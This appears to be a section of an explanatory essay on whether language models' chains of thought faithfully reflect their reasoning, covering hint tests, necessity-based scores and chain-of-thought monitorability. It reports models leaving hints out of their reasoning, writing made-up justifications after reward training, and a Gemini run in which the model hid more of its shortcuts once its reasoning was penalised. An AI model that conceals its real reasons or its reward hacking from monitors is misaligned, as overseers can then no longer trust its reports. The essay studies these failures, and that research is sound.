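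Follow-up work has extended the approach without reaching frontier scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to choose steps in computer-checked proofs, a harder task than closing a string. Its sparsest models had about 42 million non-zero weights, 10% of the total, which is still in the tens of millions where Gao and colleagues ran into difficulty.

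## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons are its reasons

The explanations that users of a language model see are usually written by the model itself. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. The model produces this passage one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A common test is to add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Models have mentioned the hint in 25% to about 90% of such cases, depending on the model. These scores can mislead if training rewards or penalises what the model writes in its reasoning.

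### The hint test

Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, with a hint the second time. The hint might be a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model first answers B and then C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful account of the second answer should mention it. The score counts only these cases:

hint score = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers that the hint changed

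Suppose a hint changes 40 of a model's 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The score is 10/40 = 25%. In the other 30 cases, the reasoning gives some other argument for the new answer, which may look sensible to a reader who doesn't know that the hint changed it.

A model can have high or low accuracy on the same questions with the same hint score. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right without hints. If the hints point to the correct answers and fix its 40 mistakes, accuracy rises to 100%. If they point to wrong answers and spoil 40 of its correct ones, accuracy falls to 20%. In both cases, the hint score is 25% if the reasoning mentions the hint for 10 of the 40 changed answers, and 100% if it mentions the hint for all of them. F1 doesn't measure this either, because it is calculated from the same answers as accuracy.

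*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives another example. About 6.7% of the answers marked correct in MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, are wrong. These errors distort a model's measured accuracy but not its hint score, which does not use the answer key.

The hint score may depend, though, on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test with only one kind of hint would have given a very misleading estimate of how often this model acknowledges hints.

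### Results since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. They added cues to the prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as using their reasoning to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues.

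In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young notes that the unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so the models did not omit the hints for lack of space.

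Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

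How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They were least likely to mention consistency hints (35.5%), which present the answer as one the model has already given, and sycophancy hints (53.9%), which present it as somebody's opinion. Young had expected the lowest scores for hints in metadata and hints that exploit the grading system.

Some of the variation comes from the judging. If the reasoning contains "the professor suggests C, so let me check C", one judge may count that as acknowledging the hint, while another may think it only repeats the prompt. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall score varied by 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between studies with different judges therefore mean little, but the 50-point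 range among Young's 12 models is too wide for the judging to explain.

Someone who reads only a model's final answer usually gets an explanation that doesn't mention the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

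Newer models are not necessarily more open about their reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, according to Young. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the models often made up false justifications for the wrong answers instead.

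That training rewarded the choice of answer. In October 2026 Google described a case in which training also put pressure on the explanation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could avoid it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

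Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to further details from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts than before. Someone who used the reasoning to measure the model's behaviour would have thought the penalty was working well.

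The model mentioned 888 of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 636 at the end, a fall of 28%. The 61% fall is larger because it measures how often words about shortcuts appeared, not how many shortcuts the model mentioned.

The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run done after the developers had removed the reasoning from the penalty's input. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

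Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it had evidence from both the solutions and the reasoning. From the reasoning alone, the damaged explanations would have looked like an improvement in the model. This is an example of Lipton's worry that tuning explanations until people like them may make them misleading. Google's stated policy, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid using its monitors' outputs as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays informative.

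Rewarding models for mentioning hints might not work any better. A model could learn to mention every hint, whether or not the hint affected its answer. It would score 100%, because false acknowledgements don't lower the score, but readers could no longer tell from the mentions which answers depended on a hint.

### What a missing mention proves

A hint can also affect a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Suppose a hint that the answer is C leads a model to look for arguments for C, find a good one and write it down. The hint test would count this reasoning as unfaithful, even if the model relied on the argument. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava make this objection in a 2026 study reported by Exame. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

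The objection is fair, but it doesn't restore much confidence in the explanation. A reader who sees a good argument for C still doesn't learn that the model would have answered B without the hint. The written steps may be faithful to part of the model's reasoning but omit this fact, which is the most important one, especially if the hint was wrong. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on what it is supposed to claim, as with the three scores for loan refusals.

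Lanham and colleagues tested models in 2023 by altering the reasoning instead of the question. They cut chains of thought short or added mistakes, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If a model gives the same answer when half of its reasoning is removed, it probably did not need that half. How much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly between tasks. This test can show that a model made little use of its written reasoning, but it cannot reveal a hint that the reasoning left out.

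Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. The hint test does compare only outputs, but unlike an accuracy score, it compares them across two versions of a question. It can show that a hint changed an answer, but not how.

Hints are also artificial, and models might behave differently on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a different but sensible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and neither mentions the model's preference for yes. Reasoning models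 were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

These tests don't measure whether the reasoning helps its reader. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The number of records is not public, and nobody has explained why the checker got worse. In other studies, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. But this result resembles the one from the study on prices of flats, where people who saw a model's workings were often worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

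### Tasks that need the written reasoning

Using a hint takes almost no work, so a model that reads "the answer is C" can settle on C before it writes anything, and its written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains the poor results of earlier tests. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, at least some of the work has to happen in the text, so the text should be more informative. On this view, hint tests underestimate how much a model's written reasoning reveals about difficult decisions.

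Experiments support part of this argument. Dhoot reports in *Where does hint following and concealment arise* that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones, but wrote out the calculation when a hint required one.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument on harder tasks, one of which was to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's details. There was no planted hint. The researchers instead removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still reached the right diagnosis. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the share without it, then

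R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that must have depended on the detail. Suppose a model is right in 50% of its attempts when it knows the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not. R is then 0.10/0.50 = 20%. The score divides the share of correct answers whose reasoning mentions the influence by R, with a maximum of 1. If 2% mention it, the score is 0.02/0.20 = 0.10.

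This formula improves on the simple hint test because it accounts for answers that the model would have reached anyway. It matches a measure that Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The paper also proposes tests of whether reasoning reveals the steps a model took or a property of its output. But the formula applies only to a group of answers, so it can't show which of the correct diagnoses depended on the patient's sex.

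To make sure that the models needed written reasoning, Bürger and colleagues also separately analyzed cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical detail at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Justification after the fact cannot explain this, because the model had no correct answer to justify before it started writing.

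Bürger and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model can need written reasoning to complete a task without needing it for a particular fact to influence the answer. To reach a diagnosis, for example, a model may have to write out several steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but it can then take the patient's age into account in a single step without writing anything about age. They suspect that Emmons and colleagues got better results because the influence in those experiments itself took many steps to process. Reasoning may well be reliable in that situation, but this is still a hypothesis.

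One could dispute whether the model should have mentioned these details. No useful explanation can list everything, and a doctor might also let a patient's sex shift the odds slightly without writing it down. Bürger and colleagues assume that a detail is important enough to mention if its effect is not very small, and they excluded details that raised the chance of the correct answer by less than about eight percentage points. With a higher threshold, they would have found fewer failures.

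Still, the simple influences that hint tests cover are often the ones people most need to know about. A loan applicant's address could affect a decision in one step, just as a professor's opinion can affect an exam answer. The necessity argument gives some reason to trust a long calculation a model writes out, but much less reason to trust that nothing else affected the result.

### How better pretraining changes the test

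Whether a task needs written reasoning also depends on the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied how well models solve problems without writing anything before the answer. Models did this better when their base model, the network trained only to predict a large collection of text, had lower perplexity.

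Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token on average, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models on its main evaluation data. The logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. Developers have strong reasons to keep lowering perplexity, because models that predict text better tend to perform better on almost everything else.

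Some changes to the network's design also improved the ability to reason without writing. Wang and colleagues call this ability an imperfect proxy for how much people can learn from a chain of thought, because a model that could solve a problem without writing might still write out its real reasoning. They still conclude that the written reasoning of more capable models will probably become less informative.

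Models can already do considerable reasoning without writing it down. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour without writing out any reasoning, a tenfold improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may therefore not need to write out a calculation that an older one did, so evidence that written reasoning is reliable on some task may not carry over to a model's successor.

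Researchers can at least measure this change. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects evidence of the same link between perplexity and silent reasoning. Draganover asks every leading developer to publish its base models' perplexity and how long people need for the tasks those models can do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has already done so.
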